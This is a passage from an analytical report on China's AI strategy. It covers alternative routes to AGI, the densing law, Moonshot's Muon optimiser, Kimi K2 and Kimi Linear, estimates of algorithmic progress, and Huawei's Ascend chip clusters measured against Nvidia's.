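Hannas and colleagues argue that the Chinese state is deliberately backing several routes at once, and that this could give China an advantage if language models stall. Official documents support the first claim fairly well. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued a plan for general AI that called for "exploring new paths", including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said China must pursue general AI in multiple ways. A month later Haidian, the Beijing district where many AI companies have their offices, published a three-year plan for embodied AI.

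None of this amounts to a rejection of language models. In the relevant part of the Beijing plan, four of the five items concern large models and only the last concerns new paths. It is hard to tell from such documents how much money each route gets.

CSET's later study of Wuhan examines the city's attempt to use embodied AI in industry, commerce and public administration. The researchers think AI that learns from real-world data in this way could become a path to AGI. But a city can have good economic reasons to use such systems even if nobody in its government has a view about AGI. Likewise, the Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the five-year plan that began in 2026 name embodied AI and brain-computer interfaces among the industries that should become new sources of growth. Making them industrial priorities is little evidence of a view on how to reach AGI.

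Beijing may have another motive for supporting Zhu in particular. He argues that an AI should have built-in values that match those of its users. Hannas and colleagues suggest that this appeals to officials who worry about language models because nobody can fully predict or censor what the models will write.

### Which doubts came first

The controls can't have caused Zhu's position, which was public by 2017 and had the backing of an institute by 2020. At a large AI conference in Beijing in May 2017, a panel that included Huang Tiejun also debated whether to continue with deep learning on big data or look for another way to general AI, according to the transcript in 活动家's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017). Two months later, the State Council's national AI plan listed brain-inspired computing among the basic theories that China should develop. Zeng's group released BrainCog, its software platform for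 spiking networks, in July 2022.

Most of the statements in the CSET study are harder to interpret. Shum's remark is about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than two months after the first chip rule. Someone who began criticising large language models in 2023 may have been reacting to the chip rule, to ChatGPT or to the sudden rush of Chinese companies into the field. The research papers don't help much, because only three of CSET's 24 date from before October 2022 and, judging by their titles, those three are about using and improving existing models.

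Several of the critics complain about how much computing power language models use. Zhang lists low computational efficiency among their problems, and Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, says that they consume too much data and computing power. But none of the scientists whom Hannas and colleagues quote gives the export controls as a reason for doubting that language models lead to AGI.

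Zhu's scientific objections to scaling predate the chip controls, but after the controls he also used them to make a political argument. In Yuan's account of the January 2025 interview, Zhu said that the United States promotes a story in which data, compute and chips are "insurmountable barriers" for everyone else. He thought this story discourages Chinese companies from investing, draws capital to America and raises the value of its technology giants. He called it a misconception that compute alone decides who reaches general AI, and he wanted China to stop depending on foreign technology and ideas. He did not say that China should try another route because it lacked chips.

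SpikingBrain shows a more practical effect of scarcity. Pan and colleagues list training on non-Nvidia hardware among their main aims and mention the need for efficiency "under limited resources", though they don't mention the export rules. The institute's brain-inspired research is older than the controls, but there would have been much less reason in 2021 for a project to prove that it works on MetaX chips. Officials may also have become more willing to fund such work once American chips were scarce. If so, the controls affected how much support the alternatives received, though the ideas already existed.

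DeepSeek's success did not change Zhu's mind. In late March 2025, two months after R1, he was still urging China to seek theoretical and philosophical breakthroughs instead of following Western paths, Cai (2025) reported in the South China Morning Post. Poo did not regard R1 as a fundamental invention. No other critic on CSET's list has clearly and publicly dropped his doubts because of DeepSeek. Tang and Huang already expected scaling to bring further progress, so they had few doubts to drop. Xu's team made use of R1 by training SpikingBrain's reasoning on examples that other researchers had distilled with DeepSeek's method.

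### The case for language models

Supporters of language models argue that predicting words can require understanding. Hannas and colleagues cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who credits the idea to his former student Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever has illustrated it with a detective novel, where a model can reliably predict the murderer's name on the last page only if it has understood the plot. Hinton thinks that language models already reason in order to predict, that prediction is a plausible account of how the brain learns, and that scale will solve some of the models' remaining problems. Larger models later passed tests that smaller ones had failed. GPT-4, for example, did better than GPT-3.5 on questions about what other people know and believe.

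Hannas and colleagues answer that scores on standard tests can reflect pattern matching, and that larger models still make things up. They also cite research suggesting that large models' new abilities seemed to appear suddenly partly because of how researchers measured them. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because an ability that grows smoothly with scale is still growing, and a lab can plan for it more easily.

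There is also a historical argument against Zhu's plan to build knowledge of physics, causes and values into AI. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly tried to put human understanding into AI systems, and that general methods using more computation had overtaken these efforts each time. Zhu could reply that the next advance may not come the same way, and that a crow's brain runs on a fifth of a watt. But the crow proves only that an efficient solution exists. Zhu has been looking for a way to build one since 2010, and in that time large language models have learned to write software and solve competition mathematics.

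## Measuring and raising capability per unit of compute

Most Chinese work on efficiency accepts the large language model approach and tries to get more out of each parameter, token or chip. A group at Tsinghua University went furthest in measuring this progress and proposed a "densing law" for how quickly the model size needed for a given ability shrinks. Yang Zhilin's company, Moonshot AI, worked on the training process, particularly on how much a model learns from each token.

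### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = N_eq / N

where N is the number of parameters the model has and N_eq is the number that a reference model would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

Nobody has built a reference model of every size, so the team estimated N_eq in two steps. It first trained six small models, with between 5 million and 800 million parameters, and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions. The models' error on these answers follows a scaling law similar to the one Hoffmann's team fitted, but without the constant term.

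Models this small score little better than chance on the benchmarks, so they can't be used to work out how error relates to score. For the second step, the team instead fitted an S-shaped curve from error to score using larger, well-trained models. To find N_eq for a new model, the team runs both curves backwards, from score to error and then from error to size, assuming the reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

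They applied this to 29 open models released since Meta's first Llama in February 2023, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama's density was below 0.1. By 2024 Google's Gemma-2-9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3. The highest density at any time rose exponentially:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

With t in days, A was about 0.0073, so density doubled every ln 2 / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

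Doubling every 95 days amounts to about a 14-fold increase in a year, so if the trend holds, a model with 5 billion parameters should match one with 70 billion from a year earlier. With the journal's slower doubling, the factor is 11 and the new model needs about 6.5 billion. In the team's own example, MiniCPM-1 matched the French model Mistral-7B about four months after Mistral-7B's release. It had 2.4 billion parameters, and the law would have predicted 2.8 billion.

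Most of the models in the preprint came from outside China, so the law describes a worldwide trend. Xiao and colleagues say it interests them mainly because inference is costly and phones have limited memory.

### What density leaves out

Density is based on parameter count, which is a poor guide to training compute. A lab can raise a small model's density just by training it on far more text. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann's team fitted, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the amount that Llama 3 used, would reach the same error as a model with about 80 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. The smaller model would have a density of 10, even though its training method was no better and its training run used nearly 50% more compute. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to larger and better training sets, so training on more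 text probably explains a big part of the rise they measured. The small model still needs much less compute to run, which matters a lot to a company with many users and few chips.

The estimates of equivalent size are also fragile. The largest reference model trained on at most about 50 billion tokens, so assuming 1 trillion is a twentyfold extrapolation. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, a few extra points on a benchmark produce a large difference in equivalent size. This makes contamination, where test questions or close copies of them get into the training data, especially damaging. The law also tracks only the densest model at each date, so one model with an inflated score can lift the whole trend. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models for this reason. They concede that many developers now mix similar data into pre-training, a problem they have not solved.

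Distillation creates another difficulty, because a small model trained on a larger one's outputs gets some of its ability from the larger model, but the formula counts only the small model's parameters. Gemma-2-9B, one of the two densest models in the preprint, was distilled from a model three times its size. But the other compressed models the team examined, which were made by distillation or by removing parameters, were less dense than the originals. Distillation evidently doesn't explain the whole trend, though some of the densest models could not have existed without a larger one.

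Facts do not seem to be compressible at all. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open models on 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year a little-known university opened. Earlier research suggests that a model can store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Storing a founding year takes about nine bits even if the model can narrow it down to the last five centuries, and better training cannot let the model infer the exact year. If the densing law applied to these questions, models of a given size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, Li found a monthly gain of 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

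Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran Li's analysis and found serious faults in other parts of it. About a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and corrections drastically changed the estimates of closed models' sizes. But the flat trend remained in every check they made. They also point out that the trend refutes the densing law only for factual recall, since models of a fixed size have improved a great deal at tasks such as programming. The gap in factual recall between DeepSeek's two V4 models fits this pattern.

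Even where the law holds, it describes how little compute a lab needs to match a score that some model has already reached, but not how much it needs to reach a score that no model has. Llama 3.1 405B, among the most capable open models in the preprint, had a lower density than several small models.

### Muon: equal steps in every direction

Moonshot's gains come from using training compute more efficiently. One comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns the error signal at each training step into changes to the parameters. For years nearly every lab used AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, proposed an alternative called Muon in 2024. Liu, Su and colleagues adapted it for large models at Moonshot in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025).

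Muon treats each table of parameters as a whole. Writing G_t for the error signal at step t, it computes

M_t = μ M_(t−1) + G_t,  M_t = U Σ Vᵀ,  O_t = U Vᵀ

M is a running total of recent signals, and μ (0.95 at Moonshot) sets how slowly old ones fade. The middle equation splits M into independent patterns of change, and Σ holds the strength of each. Muon discards the strengths and keeps the patterns, so the update O moves equally far along each pattern.

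Suppose M has the rows (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). It combines a pattern of strength 2 that raises all four numbers with a pattern of strength 0.2 that raises two and lowers the other two. If the signal stayed steady, AdamW would change all four numbers by about the same amount, which keeps the strong pattern and loses the weak one. Muon's update has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and contains both patterns equally. This is meant to help the model also learn from weak but useful signals that a few dominant ones would otherwise outweigh.

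Computing the split exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales M down and applies a polynomial to it five times, which requires only matrix multiplications, the operation GPUs do best. Each pattern's strength x becomes

f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

After five rounds, strengths of 0.1 and 0.01 both become about 0.7. The result is approximate, but Liu and colleagues found that a more accurate version did not produce better models.

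Jordan's method worked on small models, and its advantage faded when Moonshot trained larger ones for longer. Some parameters kept growing until the 16-bit format could no longer represent them precisely. Liu and colleagues fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. They also found that Muon's steps were too small for large tables and too big for small ones, so they rescaled them. For a table with A rows and B columns, the final rule is

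W_t = W_(t−1) − η × (0.2 × √max(A, B) × O_t + λ × W_(t−1))

where η is the learning rate, which sets the overall size of the steps, and λ is the strength of the decay. The factor of 0.2 makes the steps about as big as AdamW's, so a lab can switch without having to search for new settings.

Moonshot then trained a series of models with each optimiser and fitted scaling laws to the results. Muon reached the same error with about 52% of the compute AdamW needed, hence the claimed twofold gain. Muon requires more communication between chips, because they must gather each full table before computing the update, but it uses less memory than AdamW.

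Other tests disagree about the size of the gain. *Muon* (2025), a study of the optimiser in models with latent attention and mixtures of experts, reports that Muon needs 48 to 52% of AdamW's compute, close to Moonshot's figure. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports only 10 to 15% fewer tokens for the same error, a gain of less than 1.2 times. These comparisons depend heavily on how carefully the researchers tuned AdamW and how much text they processed per step, so twofold is probably near the top of the plausible range. Rival labs have still chosen to use Muon, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V4 among the models trained with it.

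### Kimi K2: a stable run with a trillion parameters

Muon caused a new problem in larger models. In a Moonshot test with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, the attention scores, which come from multiplying queries by keys, rose above 1,000. Scores that high can make the training error jump or ruin the run, and a lab with few chips has little compute to spare for repeating weeks of work.

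*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the model it released in July of that year, describes a remedy called QK-Clip. After each step, the system looks up the highest score S_max that each attention head produced. If it is above a threshold τ, which Moonshot set to 100, the system computes

γ = τ / S_max

and multiplies the parameters that produce the head's queries and those that produce its keys by √γ each. If the highest score is 400, γ is 0.25 and both sets of parameters shrink by half, so the same query and key would now score 100. Heads that behave normally stay as they are. A well-known alternative, normalising the queries and keys themselves, does not work with DeepSeek's latent attention, which K2 uses, because the system never fully reconstructs the keys when it answers users.

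K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any jumps in the error. The scores hit the cap of 100 early and came down on their own after about 30% of the run. This is strong evidence that the method works at this scale with Moonshot's settings, but it may not work in general. *Musec* (2026) tested the method on small models and found that training still got worse as the learning rate rose. At the highest rate, training failed outright for two of the three model sizes.

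Moonshot also tried to teach K2 more with the same source text. It had a language model rewrite documents in different styles, then compared three ways of training an early version of K2 on the originals or the rewrites. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% on SimpleQA, the test of factual recall. Ten passes over a single rewrite gave 27.4%, and one pass over ten different rewrites gave 28.9%. *Kimi K2* attributes this effort to the limited supply of good human-written text, a shortage American labs face too. The rewriting also takes inference compute.

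K2's design follows DeepSeek-V3's but has more experts. Moonshot's small-scale experiments had shown that adding experts lowered the error even when the number used for each token stayed the same. K2 has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight of them for each token, a ratio of 48 to 1. To reach the same error, a model with V3's ratio of 32 to 1 would need 1.15 times as much compute, and one with a ratio of 8 to 1 would need 1.69 times as much. But Moonshot halved the number of attention heads, from 128 to 64. Keeping 128 would have lowered the error by about 1% at most, while raising the computation needed to answer by 83% on texts of 128,000 tokens.

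Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, as DeepSeek did V3. The report doesn't give the number of chips, but says that the software could run on any multiple of 32 servers because the available resources often change during training. By the usual formula, the run took

6 × 32.6 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or slightly less than V3, for a model with 1.04 trillion parameters instead of 671 billion. K2 scored 65.8 on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairs to real software on which R1 had managed 49.2. Much of that improvement must come from post-training, in which K2 practised using software tools.

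Moonshot has since released K2.5, which has about as many parameters, and K2.6. The newest result for K2.6 in Li's paper is anecdotal. Li has long tested new models on obscure facts by asking about a hacking contest at his Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o made up the names of the contest's challenges. By April 2026 K2.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could all list real ones from several years.

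### Kimi Linear: a memory that corrects itself

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, address the cost of long texts. Like SpikingBrain, their design uses linear attention with a table of fixed size. The simplest version just adds each new entry to the table, so old entries pile up and blur together. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, first checks what the table already holds. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the steps, here for a table W and a new token with key k and value v:

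v̄ = W D k,  W_new = W D + β (v − v̄) kᵀ

v̄ is the value that the table would currently return for the key k. The model stores only the difference between that and the correct value, multiplied by β, a number that it computes for each token. If β is 1 and k has length 1, the table afterwards returns exactly v for that key, so the new value replaces the old one.

D controls forgetting. An earlier method, Gated DeltaNet, faded the whole table at one rate. In Moonshot's version, D contains a separate rate for each number in a key, so the model can keep some kinds of information for a long time and drop others quickly.

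One in four layers keeps full attention, according to a summary of *Kimi Linear*, and the larger SpikingBrain model also keeps it in some layers. Only those layers need a cache that grows with the text, which cuts the memory for long texts by up to 75%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear*, the page that accompanies the code, reports that on texts of 128,000 tokens the model scores 84.3 on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, at 3.98 times the speed of full attention. With a million tokens, the model produces each new token 6.3 times as fast as one that uses latent attention throughout. On texts of 4,000 tokens, the speed is about the same.

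*Kimi Linear* makes the more surprising claim that the hybrid also beats full attention on quality in fair comparisons, including on short texts. Earlier linear designs, including SpikingBrain, had gained speed but lost some ability. However, Moonshot ran the comparisons itself, and the speed-up does little for a company whose users mostly ask short questions.

### How fast efficiency improves

The best-known worldwide estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text and fitted scaling laws in which algorithms improve over time. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95% range 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Some later estimates are nearer six times a year, and estimates for catching up with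 an existing model are higher still.

The yearly rates below follow from the reported doubling and halving times:

| What falls | What stays fixed | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Prediction error on two collections of text | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Parameters (journal version of the densing law) | Benchmark scores | 11 times |
| Parameters (preprint) | Benchmark scores | 14 times |
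| Price per token | Performance at least at GPT-3.5's level | about 25 times |

The price row comes from Xiao and colleagues, who found that a million tokens at this level cost $20 in December 2022 and $0.075 in August 2024. Prices fall faster than parameter counts because they also reflect better chips, better serving software and thinner margins. Parameter counts fall faster than training compute because labs train small models on more text. Distillation or well-chosen data can raise benchmark scores without much changing how well a model predicts ordinary text.

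Gains from better algorithms also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains to two changes. At 2023 compute levels, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer accounts for 72% of the improvement (measured on a logarithmic scale), and the better balance of parameters and data that Hoffmann's team found accounts for most of the rest. Such changes matter much less in small runs. For a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations in the study together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. A single yearly rate of progress therefore averages over rare jumps and overstates the gains in small runs. Chinese labs' runs are not small, since they use a billion times more compute than 10¹⁵ FLOP. But if gains keep growing with scale, a new algorithm will help the lab with the biggest cluster most.

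The distinction between catching up and advancing the frontier probably matters most for China. A lab that wants to match a year-old model knows the goal is reachable and roughly how to get there. It can read the papers, avoid the leader's failed experiments, train on the leader's outputs and aim at known tests. A lab at the frontier has none of these advantages. A Chinese lab could therefore match last year's best American model with a tenth of the compute and still be unable to match this year's.

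### Spending the gain

A lab can use an efficiency gain to reduce the compute it needs or to train a better model with the compute it has. If Muon really halves the compute needed to reach a given error, a lab with Chinchilla's compute budget could train an equally good model with half of it. Or it could use the whole budget, which would lower the error predicted by the Hoffmann team's scaling law from 1.94 to about 1.91. Knowing the efficiency gain isn't enough to decide whether so small a drop is worth the money.

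Xiao and colleagues recommend that developers save compute by maximising density rather than performance, an aim close to what Tang Jie later called "intelligence efficiency". Their argument is commercial. If a model half the size can match any new model about three months later, the developer of a very large model has little time to earn back its cost. This is persuasive for a company that sells answers to routine questions, but less so for a lab that wants AGI and values being first to reach a new level of ability.

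The group's assumptions also support training larger models. As Tsinghua University describes it, the group's core hypothesis is that models of different sizes have the same density if their developers use the same methods and train them fully. If so, the methods that let a 5-billion-parameter model match last year's 70-billion-parameter models would also let a 70-billion-parameter model match one with a trillion. Moonshot used its efficiency gains to train a larger model. K2 is 50% larger than V3 but took about as much compute to train.

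## Huawei chips and Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

Once a lab has used up its efficiency gains, it needs more computing power to train a better model. If it can't get enough Nvidia chips, it can try using a larger number of weaker Chinese chips instead. Huawei, the telecoms company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, has built its strategy on this substitution. Since 2025 Beijing has helped Huawei by limiting purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to allow.

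Huawei bases its argument for more chips on the same premise as the scaling route. In the keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, granted that DeepSeek had found ways to train models with much less compute, but said that AGI would still need "a massive amount of computing power". Huawei earns its AI revenue mainly from hardware, so he had a commercial reason to say this.

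### 384 chips in one machine

Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two chips in one package. According to *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on software for 910C systems, each half has 64 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 1.6 terabytes per second. The package is rated at about 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly three-quarters of the speed of an H100 and less than a third of the speed of each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack, the GB200 NVL72.

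Huawei makes up the difference by using more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of them so closely that software can treat them as one machine, which the industry calls a supernode. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a layout in which 12 racks hold 48 servers of eight chips each, and four more racks hold only central switches. Each server has seven switches, and each of those connects to 16 central switches. Each central switch has 48 ports, one for every server. Data can therefore get from any server to any other through a single central switch, and the links out of a server have as much capacity as the links inside it. Huawei's engineers report that transfer speed drops by less than 3% when data leaves a server.

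DeepSeek had to design V3 around a much slower network, where each H800 could send only 50 gigabytes per second to chips in other servers. A 910C can send about 350 gigabytes per second to any of the other 383 chips in its system, so V3's four-server limit would serve little purpose there. Huawei can spread a mixture-of-experts model very widely on such a network. In its tests with DeepSeek's R1, it gave each expert its own half of a chip, across 320 halves.

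Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares the two systems:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (quadrillion operations per second) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Electrical power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

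Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same amount of arithmetic. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) put the figure at 2.5 times in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. Some of the extra electricity powers the links between chips. Copper cables can't span 16 racks at the required speeds, so each system needs 6,912 transceivers to turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced an optical design for 256 chips in 2022 but never put it into production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

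The extra electricity is affordable. A CloudMatrix draws about 320 kilowatts more than the GB200 racks needed to match it, which would use about 240. Over a year of continuous use, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference costs about $280,000, which is little for a machine with 384 advanced chips. Patel and colleagues add that China's electricity supply has grown since 2011 by as much as the whole American grid provides, and they conclude that China is short of chips but not of power.

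But the weakness of this approach is that Huawei's system needs more than three times as many chip packages as Nvidia's for the same computing power. Each Huawei system uses 768 processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) and 3,072 stacks of fast memory, which are the parts China has the most trouble making.

### Ren Zhengfei's argument

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, made the best-known case for the strategy in an interview on the front page of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, on 10 June 2025. He said the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its single chips were still a generation behind. He said the company compensated with "math for physics", alternatives to Moore's Law, and clusters in place of single chips, and he thought the results were practical.

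The physics is mostly about transistor size, because smaller transistors let a chip do more arithmetic per square millimetre and per watt. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for the smallest transistors, and China cannot import them. Ren's alternatives include joining two dies in one package. The mathematics includes algorithms that reach a result with fewer or simpler operations, though owners of Nvidia chips can generally use these too.

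Other Huawei executives have made similar arguments. Xu said in 2024 that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time and should build its computing on the processes available to it. Zhang Ping'an, who runs the company's cloud business, described the strategy as trading space, bandwidth and energy for computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. They claimed that Huawei did not need to match Nvidia's individual chips, and none of them predicted that it soon would.

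The arithmetic behind this claim is simple:

effective speed = number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed actually used

More chips can make up for slower ones as long as the cluster uses them efficiently. Communication delays, which the CloudMatrix network addresses, can reduce that efficiency, and so can breakdowns. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips work in step, so one failure can halt the whole run until the system restarts from a saved copy. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. A cluster with three times as many equally reliable chips would stop about once an hour.

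Ascend chips were less reliable than that in 2025. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes frequent random crashes from which the system did not recover. It also says that a model written for one version of Ascend could need substantial changes to run on the next. Ren's argument works in theory, but Huawei still had to show that such a cluster could keep running.

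### Atlas 950: more chips, better links

In his 2025 keynote, Xu announced the Atlas 950, a supernode of up to 8,192 new Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets. He said it would perform 8 quintillion 8-bit operations per second and deliver 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's upcoming NVL144 rack. That rack holds 72 chip packages with two dies each, hence the 144 in its name. On these figures, one Nvidia package has about as much computing power as 17 of Huawei's new chips.

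The new chip is not much faster than the 910C. It is rated at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the rate of Nvidia's 2022 H100. The 910C can do about 1,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit whole numbers. Huawei expected the full Atlas 950 to train models 17 times as fast as a 384-chip system, but it has 21 times as many chips, so each chip would contribute about 20% less than in the smaller system.

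The improvements are in the links between chips, which are 2.5 times as fast, and in memory, which the 950DT reads at 4 terabytes per second. The 950DT also supports the kind of 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used to train V3. The 910C does not, so a lab using it would have to fall back on 16-bit numbers or adapt its training to whole numbers.

Huawei has since shown smaller versions. The Atlas 950 at Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to Jin (2026), in *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти*. At the rated speed, 1,024 chips would be slightly slower than a single Nvidia NVL144 rack, although the system is described in the headline as several times faster. Only the full system would have the advantage that Xu described.

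In September 2026 Huawei said the Atlas 950 was in commercial use and presented a successor built from 4,096 Ascend 960 chips. In the keynote, Xu had promised a 960 system with up to 15,488 chips. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the new system puts its optical parts close to the processors, which replaces 40,000 separate optical modules and saves more than 550 kilowatts. That is as much as a CloudMatrix 384 uses. Huawei also brought the first 960 chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

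Nvidia's hardware has also improved. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that engineering samples of Nvidia's newest rack served R1 with 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200 system. These are early results, but they suggest that the electricity penalty in the table above may understate the current gap.

### What labs have trained on Ascend

Huawei's own Pangu models are the strongest evidence that large training runs on Ascend are possible. In *Pangu Ultra* (April 2025), Huawei researchers reported training a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips. The model uses all its parameters for every token, so the usual formula gives

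6 × 135 × 10⁹ × 13.2 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or about three times as much as V3 and slightly more than V4-Pro. If the report is accurate, Ascend clusters could handle a run of that size a year before V4.

A dense model of this kind needs simpler communication between chips than a mixture of experts does. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (May 2025) describes a Huawei mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, that uses eight of 256 experts for each token. This makes it very similar to DeepSeek's V3. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reported using 30% of their peak speed, while DeepSeek's H800s had reached 33 to 39% of their 16-bit peak.

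Running at 30% of peak, about 14 CloudMatrix systems could do the computation for V4-Pro's training run in 90 days. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would occupy about 740 systems for 90 days, if that many could work together at 30% of peak. Huawei had deployed just over 1,000 in total by September 2026. There are enough Ascend chips for several runs like DeepSeek's, but a single run on the scale of the largest American ones would take up most of the CloudMatrix systems.

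Nobody outside Huawei has confirmed the Pangu results in full. The company promised to publish its models, but nobody can tell from a model's parameters which chips it was trained on. In mid-2025 critics also accused Huawei of basing a smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE, on Alibaba's Qwen. An anonymous account, apparently from inside the company, said that one team had repackaged Qwen while others did the slow work of training from scratch. Huawei's AI laboratory denied copying. The accusation is not directly about the two larger models, but it is a reason to want outside evidence for them.

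Zhipu, which has been on an American trade blacklist since January 2025, announced an image-generation model called GLM-Image in January 2026 and said it had trained the model from start to finish on Huawei's servers and software. This is modest evidence about large-scale training, because GLM-Image has only about 16 billion parameters and the larger part of it started from an existing Zhipu language model. For GLM-5, Zhipu's much bigger language model of February 2026, Reuters described Chinese chips only as hardware for inference.

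The best-known reported failure to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips is DeepSeek's. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to train R1's successor on Ascend. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, and the model was late. DeepSeek has not confirmed this account. MERICS says DeepSeek had already judged the Ascend 910C inadequate for training.

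The same month, DeepSeek said that a number format in its V3.1 model was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips, and Chinese chip shares rose sharply. The format restricts the scaling factors of 8-bit numbers to powers of two, which simplifies the circuits. The Ascend 950 supports a standard with the same restriction. Geopolitechs doubted that DeepSeek was committing to Chinese hardware, and the remark is at least as consistent with keeping that option open.

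The evidence from V4 is firmer, though mainly about inference. DeepSeek's tests of V4's communication method on Huawei's Ascend chips show that the company had put serious engineering work into Ascend, but not that it trained V4 on those chips.

### Serving models is easier

Ascend chips have a much better record in inference than in training. A company can divide its users among many separate groups of chips, so a crash interrupts only some conversations. The parameters are fixed, and memory bandwidth, which matters most for inference, is a relative strength of the 910C.

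Zuo and colleagues ran R1 on a CloudMatrix and compared the results with DeepSeek's published figures for its H800s. Each Huawei chip generated 1,943 tokens per second, compared with 1,850 for each H800. Each Huawei chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second, compared with 4,026 for each H800, not counting text that DeepSeek's system had already stored. R1's accuracy on the CloudMatrix was comparable to that of DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks.

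These results come from Huawei and the Chinese start-up SiliconFlow themselves. The comparison somewhat favors Huawei because it ran controlled tests, while DeepSeek's figures are averages from a live service with unpredictable demand. Output per Huawei chip fell to 538 tokens per second when Huawei required a new token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50. Still, the figures are plausible for chips with similar memory bandwidth, and customers evidently find the chips good enough to use. Huawei Cloud says its Ascend service grew from 321 to 1,714 customers in the year to August 2025.

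### How many chips China can make

Huawei says it had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 by September 2026. The increase of about 700 systems would take about 270,000 chips, which is a rough minimum because it leaves out 910Cs in ordinary servers and all of the newer Ascend 950s. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. At the 910C's rated speed, those dies would provide as much computing power as about 600,000 H100s.

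These numbers are higher than earlier ones. According to MERICS, Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips in 2024, when Nvidia sold more than a million H20s in China. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. The forecasts are hard to compare because some count dies, others count packages, and some count only chips that China can make itself.

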